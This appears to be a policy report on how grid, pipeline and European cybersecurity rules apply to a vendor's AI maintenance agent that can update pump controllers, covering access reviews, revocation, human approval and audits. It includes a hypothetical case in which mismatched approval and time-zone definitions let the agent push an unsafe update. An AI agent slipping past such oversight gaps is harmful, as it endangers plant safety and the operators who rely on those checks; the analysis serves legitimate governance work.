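Each operator classifies its own systems under CIP-002. A device is in scope if its loss or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment the grid needs to run reliably. A turbine controller would normally meet that test, but a maintenance ticket system would not. Operators may not consider backups when they apply the test. Having a main pump was a good reason for the power company to let the agent update the standby pump, but it could not exempt the standby pump's controller from the standards.

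The operator then assigns each system to one of three tiers. Systems at large control centres are high impact. Systems at smaller control centres, in ultra-high-voltage transmission, and at large substations and power plants are medium impact. All other systems in scope are low impact, and most systems are in this tier.

Most of the requirements apply only to the upper two tiers. They include background checks, a defined electronic perimeter, control over configuration changes, and recovery plans. CIP-003 requires a much shorter security plan for low-impact systems. For its paperwork estimates, FERC assumes that 1,579 operators have duties under CIP-003 but only about 400 have duties under most of the other standards. It estimates that paperwork for all the standards takes 833,369 hours and costs $64.4 million a year, excluding the cost of the security measures themselves.

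The standards set common requirements, but each operator chooses how to meet them. FERC describes the standards as "results-based" and says that they "do not specify a technology or method to achieve compliance". To detect malicious traffic, for example, one operator could route the communications of all its sites through a central monitoring device, while another could put a sensor at each site. An operator can also choose, site by site, whether to guard the whole site or each system within it. FERC expanded these options in a separate rule on virtualization in March 2026.

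Operators decide which traffic is necessary and may let through only that traffic, but Folkerth says they must record why each permitted connection is necessary. They have to write, for instance, that the plant uses a certain industrial protocol to send data to the archive at the control centre, not just that a network port carries that protocol. A company that let the vendor's agent in from the cloud would have to record a similar reason for the agent's connection.

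### A new floor for the smallest sites

The rules for low-impact sites are light because a single one matters little to the grid. But if 30 solar plants of 80 megawatts each used the same remote-access service, an attacker who took over that service could disconnect them all at once, removing 2,400 megawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Classifying each site separately doesn't account for this risk. NERC's review team concluded that low-impact systems could have a higher impact in a coordinated attack, and recommended stronger protection within the low tier.

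FERC accepted that reasoning in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). It added that an attacker could use a low-impact system to reach a medium- or high-impact one. The vendor's maintenance agent would create the kind of common path that worried the reviewers, because it would hold credentials at many sites.

CIP-003-11 adds three controls for systems that outsiders can reach over a network:

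- The operator must authenticate each user before the user gets onto a network that contains low-impact systems.
- It must protect passwords and other login information on the way there.
- It must detect known or suspected malicious communications in all traffic in and out. The version now in force, CIP-003-9, requires this only for vendors' remote access.

Existing duties still apply. Operators that give vendors access must have ways to determine when a vendor has access and to disable that access.

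Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that the standard was inadequate because it requires operators to detect an intruder but not to take any particular action in response. Haddad pointed to Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against US infrastructure, as evidence that intruders persist when nobody responds. He wanted regional security centres and support for small utilities, while Ravnitzky wanted response deadlines and mandatory separation of networks. FERC acknowledged that the standard contains no explicit response requirement except after a disruption, but declined to add one. It noted that operators must already have incident response plans, and it encouraged NERC to cover response times in future guidance. Folkerth reads the standard more strictly and thinks it implies a duty to activate the plan when an operator detects something suspicious. Under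 either reading there is no deadline, so an operator that noticed the agent sending strange commands could wait until the next day to cut it off without breaking any time limit in CIP-003-11.

The utility FirstEnergy raised a different objection in ballot comments that NERC (2024) published, saying the standard applies new concepts to low-impact systems without defining them.

The standard binds 1,673 US operators. FERC estimates that each will spend 154 hours on the additional paperwork over the first three years, at $97 an hour:

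1,673 × 154 hours = 257,642 hours

257,642 hours × $97 = $24,991,274

The cost comes to $14,938 per operator. Documents on user authentication and on protecting login information take 60 hours each, and those on malicious traffic take 20. For each of the 406 operators it classes as small, FERC adds a one-time cost of about $19,000 to implement the standard, which brings the total to $33,938 per operator. FERC concludes that this is not a significant economic impact.

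The $19,000 looks low. At FERC's hourly rate, it would pay for 196 hours, or about five weeks of one person's work, with nothing left for equipment. But in its implementation plan, NERC expects operators to hire staff and buy new technology. An operator with one site and a modern firewall might manage on that sum, but one with a dozen old substations probably could not. FERC gives no comparable figure for the other 1,267 operators.

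### Audits and penalties

Operators keep records to show that they comply with CIP-003-11, but they don't have to file anything with FERC or NERC. Staff from FERC, NERC or one of the regional bodies audit the operators periodically and rely on those records. Operators must normally keep evidence for three years, but Folkerth notes that six years can pass between audits of the low-impact requirements, and auditors may ask about any date in between. Some operators have tried to produce evidence on the spot during an audit, but that evidence shows only that the control worked on that day.

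Auditors hold operators to the requirements. According to NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2023-04 Modifications to CIP-003* (2024), the examples of suitable evidence listed with each requirement are guidance, so an operator can show compliance with other evidence.

For each violation, NERC weighs how much risk the broken requirement carries and how badly the operator broke it. According to Mondaq, penalties also depend on the operator's record, whether it reported the violation itself, how well it cooperated, and whether managers took part in an intentional violation or tried to hide one. Unintentional violations can lead to penalties too. It is an open question whether an operator could face the same penalties when an AI system made the decision that broke the rule.

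An auditor who relies on documents could still miss the forgotten modem, since nobody would have documented it, but the operator has a reason to look for it before the auditor does. Folkerth advises even operators that forbid dial-up access to plan for detecting wireless connections, which are easy to install and hard to notice.

### The case for a mandate

A small solar plant's owner who spends sensibly on security weighs the cost of a better login system against the income the plant would lose in an attack. If attackers used the plant's controllers to help black out a region, almost all of the damage would fall on other people, and the owner has no commercial reason to count it. Even a well-run small operator may therefore protect itself less than the public needs. Voluntary guidance does not change that calculation, and the operators that most need the advice are free to ignore it.

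The recent history of vendor access supports this. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers hid malicious code in a software supplier's updates, made the danger of trusted vendors widely known. Yet preparation was still inconsistent when CIP-003-9 came into force on 1 April 2026, according to pv magazine USA's *Navigating the new NERC requirements for vendor remote access* (2026). Most organisations restricted vendors in some way, but they applied the controls unevenly and often could not show that the controls worked. Some could not confidently say whether a vendor was connected at a given moment. There were connections inside equipment, in permanently open tunnels and in firewall rules that nobody had looked at since the plant opened.

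This is a practitioner's account without survey figures. It is good evidence that voluntary effort left a gap, but because it covers only the situation before enforcement, we can't use it to judge how much of the gap the mandate has closed.

A mandate also gives suppliers one set of requirements to meet. Under the CIP standards, every operator that lets vendors into low-impact systems must be able to see when a vendor's agent is connected and to cut it off. The vendor in the example can therefore build both functions once and advertise them, instead of asking each operator whether it needs them. This advantage is limited because operators choose their own tools, so the vendor still has to make its agent work with each operator's gateway.

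A mandated standard also gives small operators bargaining power. A company with one technician is unlikely to get a large vendor to accept the contract terms that the December 2025 guidance recommends. If the law required those terms, a vendor that refused them would lose the whole market rather than one small customer.

A mandated standard also gives auditors the power to check compliance. Document-based audits have weaknesses, but auditors can demand records and recommend penalties, which no participant in a purely voluntary scheme has the authority to do. A supplier or neighbouring utility, for example, has no right to inspect a plant to see whether it follows its published access rule.

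### The maintenance agent under CIP-004-7

Suppose one of the power companies has a plant with medium-impact systems that outsiders can reach over a network. The company wants the vendor's agent to read alarm histories and controller settings there and to install updates. The main rule on who gets access is NERC's *CIP-004-7*, which FERC approved in December 2021. It exempts operators with only low-impact systems. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, FERC staff connected AI tools with three of the rule's requirements, R4 to R6, in an October 2026 audit report.

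R4 requires the company to authorise electronic access based on need, and the company decides what counts as need. Every calendar quarter, it must verify that individuals with active access have authorisation records. At least every 15 months, it must check that all accounts have the right privileges and still need them. Much of this works for an agent. The company can give the agent its own account, record why the account needs to install updates, and compare active accounts with authorisation records each quarter.

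The 15-month interval between access reviews is the weak part. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* points out that access is approved on the assumption that the tool will stay roughly the same until the next review, but a vendor can change an AI tool without anyone at the utility submitting a request. The consultancy proposes reopening the approval when the tool gets new features, data connections or model versions, or when there is a change to the agent's permissions or to the points at which a human must approve its actions. CIP-004-7 does not require the approval to be reopened after any of these changes.

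R5 covers revoking access. When someone leaves, the company must remove their remote access within 24 hours. When it determines that someone changing jobs no longer needs certain access, it must revoke that access by the end of the next calendar day. For high-impact systems, it also has 30 days to change any shared-account passwords the person knew. These deadlines suit human staffing changes, but an AI agent working at the pace of the Californian grid operator's assistant could handle about 90,000 requests in 24 hours.

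R6 applies the same cycle to sensitive information about the systems, such as controller settings. The company must authorise access, review it every 15 months and remove it by the end of the day after a termination. NERC's *CIP-004-7 Technical Rationale* explains that the drafters wanted to let operators use cloud storage and outside analysis services. A person therefore has access only if they can both obtain the information and use it, so somebody who holds an encrypted file without the key does not have access. The agent, however, has to read the settings unencrypted. The AI developer's servers process the text, and the vendor's engineers may be able to open the agent's logs, so the company would have to work out which people at both suppliers can see the information. Closing the agent's account would not delete any copies in those logs.

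Several of the standard's terms assume a human being, including some in R2 and R3, which set conditions for getting access in the first place:

| Term | For a technician | For the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One person | One product can run as many copies at once |
| Training (R2) | A course before access and every 15 months | The company can put its policies in the agent's instructions, but that doesn't prove the agent will follow them |
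| Criminal history check (R3) | Seven years of records from places of residence | It has neither a residence nor a record |
| Interactive Remote Access (R5) | Logging in from outside | The agent may log in on a schedule, with nobody at a keyboard |
| Termination action (R5) | Resignation or dismissal | It could mean the end of the contract, the retirement of a model or the end of one job |
| Reassignment or transfer (R5) | A new post | A software update can give the agent new functions while its account stays the same |

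If the agent does not count as an individual, the quarterly check and most of R5 and R6 do not apply to it, even though it may be able to change more than any technician can. If it does count, the company must run a criminal history check on it. The standard accepts an incomplete check if the company does as much of it as possible and documents why it could not do the rest. The company could presumably comply by recording that the agent is eight months old and has no residence history, but this would not protect anyone.

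A more practical reading treats the people behind the agent as the individuals. The company would have the vendor run background checks on, and train, the engineers who can direct the agent or read its data, and would manage the agent's own account under the parts of R4 that cover accounts. This would address the risk of a dishonest engineer but do little about an agent that misreads a ticket, because a background check on the people behind an agent can't show how it will behave.

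The severity scale is also based on people. Failing to assess one individual before granting access is a violation of the lowest severity, and failing to assess four or more is a violation of the highest. An agent with write access to every controller in the plant might count as one individual, so failing to assess it would be a less severe violation than failing to assess four contractors who can each open a single cabinet.

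CIP-003-11 avoids some of these problems. It requires operators to authenticate each "user" but does not define the word, which Folkerth says could mean a person, an operations centre, agentic AI or any automated system. The lack of definitions that bothered FirstEnergy is useful here, because an operator can apply the rule to an AI agent without waiting for a new rule. From July 2029, the access rule for the least critical systems will fit an AI agent better than the rule for the most critical ones. The approved successor to CIP-004-7, NERC's *CIP-004-8*, does not remove this mismatch, because its stated purpose is still to reduce the risk from "individuals accessing" the grid's systems.

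## How much choice the law leaves to operators

The CIP standards are mandatory, but they mostly let operators choose their own tools. Other mandatory rules allow either more choice or less, so an operator can't tell how much it may decide for itself just by knowing that a rule is mandatory.

### Four kinds of rule for one agent

A government that wanted to control what the vendor's maintenance agent does to pump controllers could write the rule in four ways. The clauses below are invented examples.

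| Kind of rule | Clause for the maintenance agent | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed method | The agent's credential shall expire after 15 minutes, and an engineer shall approve each update with a hardware key | The settings of the login system, and the approval records for a sample of updates |
| Fixed outcome | No agent shall be able to change a controller except as part of a job the operator has authorised | Whether a tester can get the agent to make an unauthorised change, and whether one has ever happened |
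| Required risk management | The operator shall assess what the agent could damage, write a plan to prevent it, test the plan every year and correct the faults | Whether the plan covers this agent, whether staff follow it, and what the operator did about the last test's findings |
| Voluntary guidance | Operators should keep a human in the loop when an agent changes a controller | Nothing, as the inspector has no power to ask |

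Specialists call the binding kinds of regulation prescriptive, performance-based and management-based. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes prescriptive regulation as the traditional and most widely used kind. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer, sorts the three by the stage at which government steps in. Prescriptive rules fix the method and so control what a company does, performance-based rules control the outcome, and management-based rules control how the company plans.

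The fixed method is the easiest to inspect, because an inspector can simply check whether credentials expire after 15 minutes. But an operator can pass the inspection and still be unsafe if its engineer approves updates without reviewing them.

The fixed outcome is closer to what the public cares about, but the inspector has to establish that something cannot happen. A year without an unauthorised change is weak evidence when attacks are rare, and testers find only the routes they think to try. A product can also behave better in a test than in use. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and cut emissions during it.

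Inspecting risk management requires judging whether a plan is good. A consultant could write a convincing 80-page plan for the maintenance agent without anyone at the plant changing a setting.

### When each kind works

In Coglianese and Lazer's framework, the best type of rule depends on how much companies differ and how easily the regulator can measure results. If the companies are much alike, one prescribed method can suit them all. If results are easy to measure, the regulator can require a particular outcome and let companies choose how to achieve it. Management-based rules suit cases where companies differ and results are hard to measure. The article draws on food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

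The 40 operators fall into that remaining case. Their controllers, staff and backup equipment differ, and nobody can directly measure how likely the agent is to damage a pump next year.

In a separate note, Coglianese explains why a company's own plan may be better than one from the government. Companies are almost always the cheapest source of information about their own processes, but they may not have enough reason to use it for the public's benefit. The government can therefore require them to plan and leave the details to them. This argument is strong for pumps but weaker for AI agents. A water utility's technician knows the pump better than any official does, but knows no more than the official about how the agent will respond to an unusual maintenance ticket. The vendor and the AI developer know more, but a rule that binds only operators doesn't require either of them to plan.

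Management-based rules also require a lot from the regulator. Coglianese and Lazer point out that officials have to intervene at several stages and that people disagree about what good management is. A regulator with few staff may check only that the documents exist.

Some evidence suggests that required planning can work. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied US state programmes that required factories to plan how to prevent pollution, and found that factories under these rules reduced their toxic releases more than other factories. But factories report toxic releases in pounds, and operators have no similar figure for the attacks they avoided.

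Coglianese, a member of the National Academies committee behind *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, presented the committee's initial observations and reported little systematic evidence on the advantages of different regulatory designs. The committee heard from regulators and companies in fields such as pipelines, aviation and nuclear power. It also noticed that some people say "performance-based" when they mean management-based, as the US pipeline regulator seems to have done.

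### Pipelines: from prescribed measures to approved plans

In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut off fuel to much of the US East Coast for six days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security, issued two emergency directives. According to the Department of Homeland Security notice *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023), the May directive required companies to report incidents, name a coordinator who could be reached at any hour, and assess their own weaknesses. The July directive prescribed specific protective measures, a response plan, and a yearly third-party review.

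FCW's *TSA revises cyber rules for pipelines* (2022) reported that operators sent TSA more than 380 requests to use measures other than those specified in the July directive. TSA now applies these rules to about 100 companies. If the number was similar in 2021, each company made almost four requests on average. JPT's *TSA Eases Pipeline Cybersecurity Rules Issued After Colonial Hack* (2022) adds that TSA called the number of requests unprecedented but did not respond when asked how many it had granted. According to Cybersecurity Dive, TSA's head, David Pekoske, had presented these requests as built-in flexibility at a Senate hearing in 2021. The agency had 39 employees for pipelines at the time.

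Companies complained that the rules were too prescriptive and in some cases risked interrupting the flow of oil and gas. Ron Fabela of the security company SynSaber told The Record that the directive contained "kitchen sink requirements that just didn't apply to pipeline environments" (*TSA unveils updated cybersecurity regulations of oil and gas pipelines*). SynSaber sold security products for industrial plants, so Fabela knew the equipment but also had a commercial interest in the rules.

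TSA rewrote the directive in July 2022 around four outcomes:

- The OT can keep operating safely if attackers get into the office network, and the other way round.
- Nobody gets unauthorised access to critical systems.
- The operator detects threats and corrects anomalies that affect critical systems.
- The operator patches critical systems in good time, in an order based on risk.

When TSA (2022) announced the change, Pekoske explained that every company is different and that the new model accommodates those differences. DHS added that operators could adopt new technology faster as threats changed.

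TSA kept the security objectives of the earlier versions and the duty to report incidents. It also required each operator to submit a plan with specific measures and a schedule, and to follow the plan once TSA had approved it. TSA (2026) describes the approved plan as the agreed standard for inspections and says this removes subjectivity. Each pipeline company therefore writes its own binding requirements, which the government enforces, but the security objectives are the same for every company.

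TSA calls this model performance-based, but most of it is management-based by Coglianese and Lazer's definition, because operators have to plan, test and report. TSA also kept some fixed methods, as the law firm Bracewell noted in *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Directive for Critical Pipeline and LNG Facilities*.

TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) combines all three kinds of binding rule. It requires companies to prevent unauthorised access, which is an outcome, and to prioritise patches for every flaw in a catalogue kept by CISA, which is closer to a prescribed method. It also requires an assessment plan, a management rule under which a company must assess at least a third of its measures each year and all of them within three years. A company that cannot apply a patch without severely degrading operations may use other mitigations but must describe them and give a timeline.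 A successor, 02F, took effect in May 2025 and kept the requirements for network separation, access control and monitoring, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025).

To use the maintenance agent on its pumping stations, a pipeline company under the 2024 text would have to list the agent's connection among the external connections to its OT and, where feasible, limit the agent's permissions to what the job needs. An inspector could ask for the firewall rules, the log files and a recording of up to 24 hours of network traffic. The inspector could then check whether the agent connected only where the plan specified, which a paper audit would not show.

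Under the 2024 text, though, a company can change its approved measures before telling TSA. It must ask TSA to amend its plan when it makes a permanent change, defined as one intended to last at least 45 days, but it has until 50 days after the change takes effect to file the request. A company that loosened its access measures for a 30-day trial of the agent would probably not have to ask at all, and one that loosened them permanently could let the agent work for seven weeks before TSA heard of it.

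Under the directive, an operator also shares liability for the failures of a contractor acting on its behalf, but it alone is responsible for compliance when an outside company provides a security service or capability. An agent that installs security patches from the vendor's cloud looks more like a service than a contractor, so the vendor might share liability if it sent a technician to install a patch, but not if an agent installed the same patch.

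The approach took a while to work, even administratively. TSA asked three companies about their experience and found that plans submitted between 2021 and 2023 often needed several revisions because operators were confused about the requirements and how much detail to give. The agency then worked with operators individually, and by January 2026 all of them had approved plans.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2023) concluded that the 2021 directives should strengthen operators' defences if implemented, but that TSA had not ensured that every operator met the requirements on time. HSToday reported that the agency had no formal system for tracking what operators did. Requiring outcomes instead of methods does not solve that problem, and it probably makes tracking harder because every operator's plan is different.

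Flexibility also takes staff time. The three companies told TSA how long the yearly updates take:

400 hours (implementation plan) + 80 (response plan) + 160 (assessment plan) + 160 (records) = 800 hours

That is about 40% of one person's working year. A large pipeline company can spare the time, but the water utility's technician could not spend two days a week on paperwork. TSA applies the directives only to the top 100 of more than 2,200 pipeline operators, and those 100 carry 85% of the hazardous liquids and natural gas. We therefore know that large companies can work under such a regime, but we know little about small ones. TSA has not published figures on whether the new version prevented more attacks than the old one.

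The regime is also provisional. TSA issued the directives under emergency powers and has to keep renewing them. It proposed permanent rules for pipelines and railways in *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* in November 2024, but was still relying on the directives in January 2026.

### FERC's virtualization rule: exceptions without prior approval

In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) also gave operators more choice of methods. It approved 11 revised CIP standards that let operators use virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers. The old standards were written for systems that stay on a particular server behind a fixed perimeter, but a virtual machine can move. Operators do not have to use virtual machines.

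The revision also changed what happens when equipment cannot meet a requirement. Since 2008, an operator in that position had needed to apply for a technical feasibility exception, justify the request, propose a comparably strong alternative protection and plan how it would eventually do without the exception. FERC created the process so that operators would not have to scrap long-lived equipment early.

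NERC replaced "where technically feasible" with "per system capability" in nine requirements and added the new phrase to six others. An operator that can show that a system cannot perform the required action no longer asks for permission. It chooses an equally effective alternative and keeps a record for the auditors.

FERC accepted two reasons for this. First, some equipment cannot comply. A group of operators in the Midwest gave satellite clocks and the control panels of security doors as examples. Second, the old process delayed security improvements, because operators had to get approval again whenever they added a device to an existing exception, even if it was another door panel with the same protection as the last.

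But FERC worried that nobody would know how many exceptions operators were taking unless an audit happened to find them. It also found that the duty to provide an alternative appeared only in NERC's petition and comments, and not in the standards themselves. FERC therefore ordered NERC to do three things:

- write clear criteria for when operators may use the exception, how they document it and what alternative protection they owe
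- make operators report each use, with the requirement concerned, the reason and the alternative
- send FERC a yearly anonymised report on the number of exceptions, the requirements and types of equipment involved, and the alternatives in use

So the security objective stays fixed, and operators must still provide equally effective protection, but they no longer need prior approval. TSA also let operators choose their methods, but it required them to get their plans approved first. TSA inspectors therefore know in advance what to look for. FERC's approach is quicker, but a bad alternative could stay in place until an auditor or a NERC analyst noticed it.

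Suppose one of the power companies has a controller that accepts only a single shared password, so it cannot tell the maintenance agent from a technician. Under the new standards, the company could document that limit and rely on a gateway that gives each user a separate identity. An auditor would then check whether the controller cannot distinguish between users and whether the gateway is the only way to reach the controller.

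The exception covers what equipment cannot do, but an agent raises a different problem, because an operator might know exactly what it is technically able to do and still be unable to predict what it will do. The equipment maker GE Vernova also asked FERC to address systems that run in the cloud, which bears directly on the vendor's agent, but FERC replied that this was outside the scope of the proceeding.

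MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, wanted NERC to keep a central catalogue of devices that cannot comply and the protections that auditors had accepted for them. A company with an old controller could have looked up how others had protected theirs. FERC declined to adopt any commenter's specific proposal and left the design of the programme to NERC, so NERC could still build such a catalogue.

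Operators could choose to adopt the new standards from late November 2026, six months after the order took effect, and FERC wanted the criteria ready by then. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 as the date they become mandatory. But the order sets that date as the start of the first quarter that begins at least 24 months after 26 May 2026, which seems to be 1 July 2028. Nobody yet knows how operators will use the exception.

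### European law on operators and on AI

The European Union has one law for the security of operators and another for AI systems, and the maintenance agent could fall under both.

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, drinking water, health and digital infrastructure. Member states had to write it into national law by 17 October 2024, and many were late. The directive is mainly management-based, requiring operators to take appropriate and proportionate measures against the risks to their systems, considering the state of the art and the cost. These measures must cover subjects including access control, supply-chain security, incident handling and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. The directive doesn't mention AI agents, but an operator could hardly assess its supply chain properly without considering a vendor's agent that has write access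 to its pumps.

Senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable for breaches. Operators must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For the most important operators, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive generally applies only to organisations that are medium-sized or larger, so a water utility with one technician would usually be exempt unless its government decided otherwise. Member states may also set stricter rules, so a vendor that sells across Europe can face different versions of the same duty.

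The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products. It classes a system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Most duties fall on the provider, which in the example is probably the vendor. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, build in logging and human oversight, and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For this category, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. The operator must follow the system's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months.

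These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone them for this category to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards that providers need were late.

Whether they would apply to the maintenance agent depends on what it does. A safety component protects people, property or the infrastructure itself. An agent that only reads alarm histories and drafts tickets is probably not one, but the same product might well be if it also adjusts the alarm threshold that triggers the shutdown of an overheating pump. Mondaq advises power generators with European operations or customers to work out whether their systems qualify.

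*Regulatory Markets* (2023) observes that nearly all AI regulation in the West so far, mandatory or voluntary, is management-based. That description fits both European laws fairly well.

### The argument over voluntary guidance in the United States

In 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked how to secure AI agents and received more than 930 comments. Cybersecurity Dive summarised the replies of several industry groups. TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted guidelines that define performance. It opposed "premature, overly prescriptive, or one-size-fits-all requirements" and warned that rigid mandates could freeze security practice before anyone knows which techniques are best. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for voluntary, technology-neutral guidance with practical examples that each company can adapt to its own risks.

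The software group BSA questioned fixed methods because agents switch between tools, which makes a static policy difficult to enforce, and do not always respond in the same way, which makes them hard to control with rule-based security. This is a good argument against writing down every permitted step, but a weaker one against controls outside the agent, since a gateway can refuse a logic change even when the agent's behavior is unpredictable.

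TechNet's warning has some support from the record. A rule like CIP-003-11 takes more than six years from request to enforcement, so a credential format that NERC prescribed today might be obsolete by the time it was enforced. But this is an objection to fixed methods, and a government could avoid the problem by requiring an outcome or a plan instead. TechNet itself praised aviation's outcome-based standards. Those standards are mandatory, and an aircraft that fails to meet them may not carry passengers, so the example supports flexible law better than no law.

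*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on developers of the most advanced AI models, suggests that while the field is still changing, government should begin with binding high-level principles, supervise closely how companies apply them, and write more specific rules as it learns. A principle might be that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure. TSA did roughly the reverse, beginning with specific measures in an emergency and loosening them a year later. The number of requests for exceptions suggests that starting with detail caused difficulties, but with 39 employees, TSA might have got nothing done quickly if it had begun with a principle.

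Others think the absence of a minimum is the more urgent problem. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* argues that US operators are putting AI to high-risk uses without any AI-specific minimum for safety or security, and that general frameworks from NIST were never meant to provide controls for particular industries. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, recommends such technology as part of the remedy. Its description of the gap is better supported than its recommendation, because the CIP standards and the pipeline directives cover AI agents only through general access rules, and many water utilities are subject to neither.

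Lovejoy (2026), writing for the Internet Security Alliance from the perspective of the technology services company Kyndryl, takes a middle position, rejecting heavy prescription but supporting a national baseline that includes an inventory of agents, continuous monitoring and testing before deployment. Lovejoy would also make fail-safes and a way for humans to override the AI mandatory in the energy sector. Kyndryl would gain from such a baseline because it offers a registry for agents and an environment for certifying them. Still, an operator could meet most of the baseline with tools it chose itself. The water utility, for example, could satisfy an override requirement with a switch that disconnects the agent and a technician who can run the pump by hand.

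### Bills and rules still pending

No AI bill before Congress in December 2026 appears to set security requirements that operators must meet before giving an AI agent access to their systems. The main proposals would regulate the companies that develop frontier models. They could affect operators indirectly, such as by keeping a dangerous model off the market, but operators would still decide what a permitted model may do to their equipment. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

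An earlier bill, introduced in 2023 by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, came closer but did not pass. It would have let the Department of Commerce enforce standards for AI systems that significantly affect the direct management and operation of critical infrastructure. It would probably have covered an agent that could rewrite a pump's control logic.

The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks* (2024) warned that a law using the 16 official critical infrastructure sectors to decide who must follow AI rules could cover much of the economy. The sectors were drawn up for sharing information about threats, and they include casinos, ride-sharing services and makers of perfume and car paint. The Mercatus Center, which generally favours light regulation, suggested a much shorter list of systems that the country cannot do without. Anyone drafting a common minimum for AI access would also have to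 choose between a broad list and a short one, and a list based on size or national importance could easily leave out small water utilities.

The closest thing to a new nationwide duty on operators is an incident-reporting rule under CIRCIA, a 2022 law. The proposed version would give operators 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The final version went to the White House budget office for review on 1 October 2026. It is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

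The duty to report would apply whether or not AI was involved. If an attacker took over the maintenance agent and shut down a power company's pumps, the company would have to report the attack, but the rule would not require the company to check the agent before giving it access. Most small businesses would be exempt.

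## Where AI suppliers and operators fail to interoperate

Suppose the market for maintenance agents grows to 25 AI suppliers, all of which want to sell to the 40 operators. If each pair makes its own arrangement, with its own login method, message format and list of permissions, they need up to 1,000 arrangements, but if everyone builds to one shared interface, they need only 65 connections. A 26th supplier would add 40 arrangements in the first case and one connection in the second. Software developers already have this problem. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, one developer described dozens of agent frameworks that each send messages in their own way, and called this an "n-squared" problem of custom glue code (*Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, 2026).

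But the 65 connections cover only the software. If each of the 25 suppliers reads the published records of all 40 operators, and each record has seven rules, as in the earlier example, the suppliers have to interpret 25 × 40 × 7 = 7,000 entries in total. A shared format only helps them find each entry. If the operators also shared their definitions, each of the 65 organisations would have to learn seven, or 455 in total. Agreeing on definitions is probably harder than agreeing on a format, because each plant's staff have used the words in their own way for years.

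Mobile operators have had common standards for decades but still have trouble connecting equipment from different makers. Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, write that open standards do not necessarily make implementations interchangeable, and that proprietary core and management systems have needed vendor-specific integration across several generations of network. They work for the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile and propose that operators own their policies and data, share resources such as roaming and open-source platforms, and buy hardware as a commodity. An infrastructure operator that did the same would keep control of its access policy, but AI suppliers would still have to work with 40 definitions of each term.

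### Two operators that publish the same words

"Read-only" has at least two meanings in a plant. The agent may read a copy of the data on a server outside the plant network, as at the water utility, or it may query the live controller without being able to change it. Querying the live controller is riskier because an old controller can slow down or stop when it receives too many queries.

Meta and the AI company Sierra are developing a Personal Agent Protocol that would let customers give their agents either read-only or write access to an account, according to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*. More detailed permissions may be added later. Two levels may be enough for a consumer checking or changing an order, but in a plant, "write" would cover both closing a maintenance ticket and rewriting the logic that starts a pump.

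"Human approval" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that an agent asks a person before every action, or that a person approves a whole "flight plan" in advance. NIST's August post mentions flight plans as a way to reduce the number of requests people click through. An operator using either method could truthfully publish "human approval: yes".

Suppose the vendor developed its agent with the power company from the earlier example. A second power company now publishes a record with the same values:

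| Field | Value both publish | What the first company means | What the second company means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read access | Read-only | A copy outside the plant network | The live controller, without changing it |
| Permission | Install updates | Security patches only | Any new software, including control logic |
| Equipment | Standby pumps | Pumps that staff have taken out of service | Pumps that start automatically if the main pump stops |
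| Human approval | Yes | The engineer on shift approves each update just before it starts | A supervisor approves the vendor's plan once a month |
| Hours for changes | 01:00 to 04:00 | Local time | Universal time, which is five hours ahead of the plant in winter |
| Life of a credential | 15 minutes | The agent must then make a new request | The software renews it until the job ends |

The agent asks the second company at one in the morning, local time, to update the controller of a standby cooling pump. The gateway rejects the request because its clock is five hours ahead and reads six, and it returns the next time it accepts changes. The agent tries again at that time, which is eight in the evening at the plant, when demand for electricity is still high.

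The decision point checks for human approval and lets the update through because a supervisor approved the vendor's plan three weeks ago. At the first company, the engineer on shift checks that the main pump is healthy before approving anything, so the vendor never built that check into the agent. The second company's supervisor assumed that the agent checked the pump.

The controller restarts, and the standby pump cannot start for four minutes. If the main pump fails in that time, the plant loses cooling and has to shut down. Yet the request matched every published value, and an investigator comparing the log with the record would find no violation.

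The operators could prevent this by replacing "human approval: yes" with four fields: who approves, what the approval covers, how old it may be, and what the approver must check first. They would also need to give a time zone for the hours and define "standby". But longer records take more work to fill in, and the water utility has only one technician to do it.

### Empty fields, old versions and weakest terms

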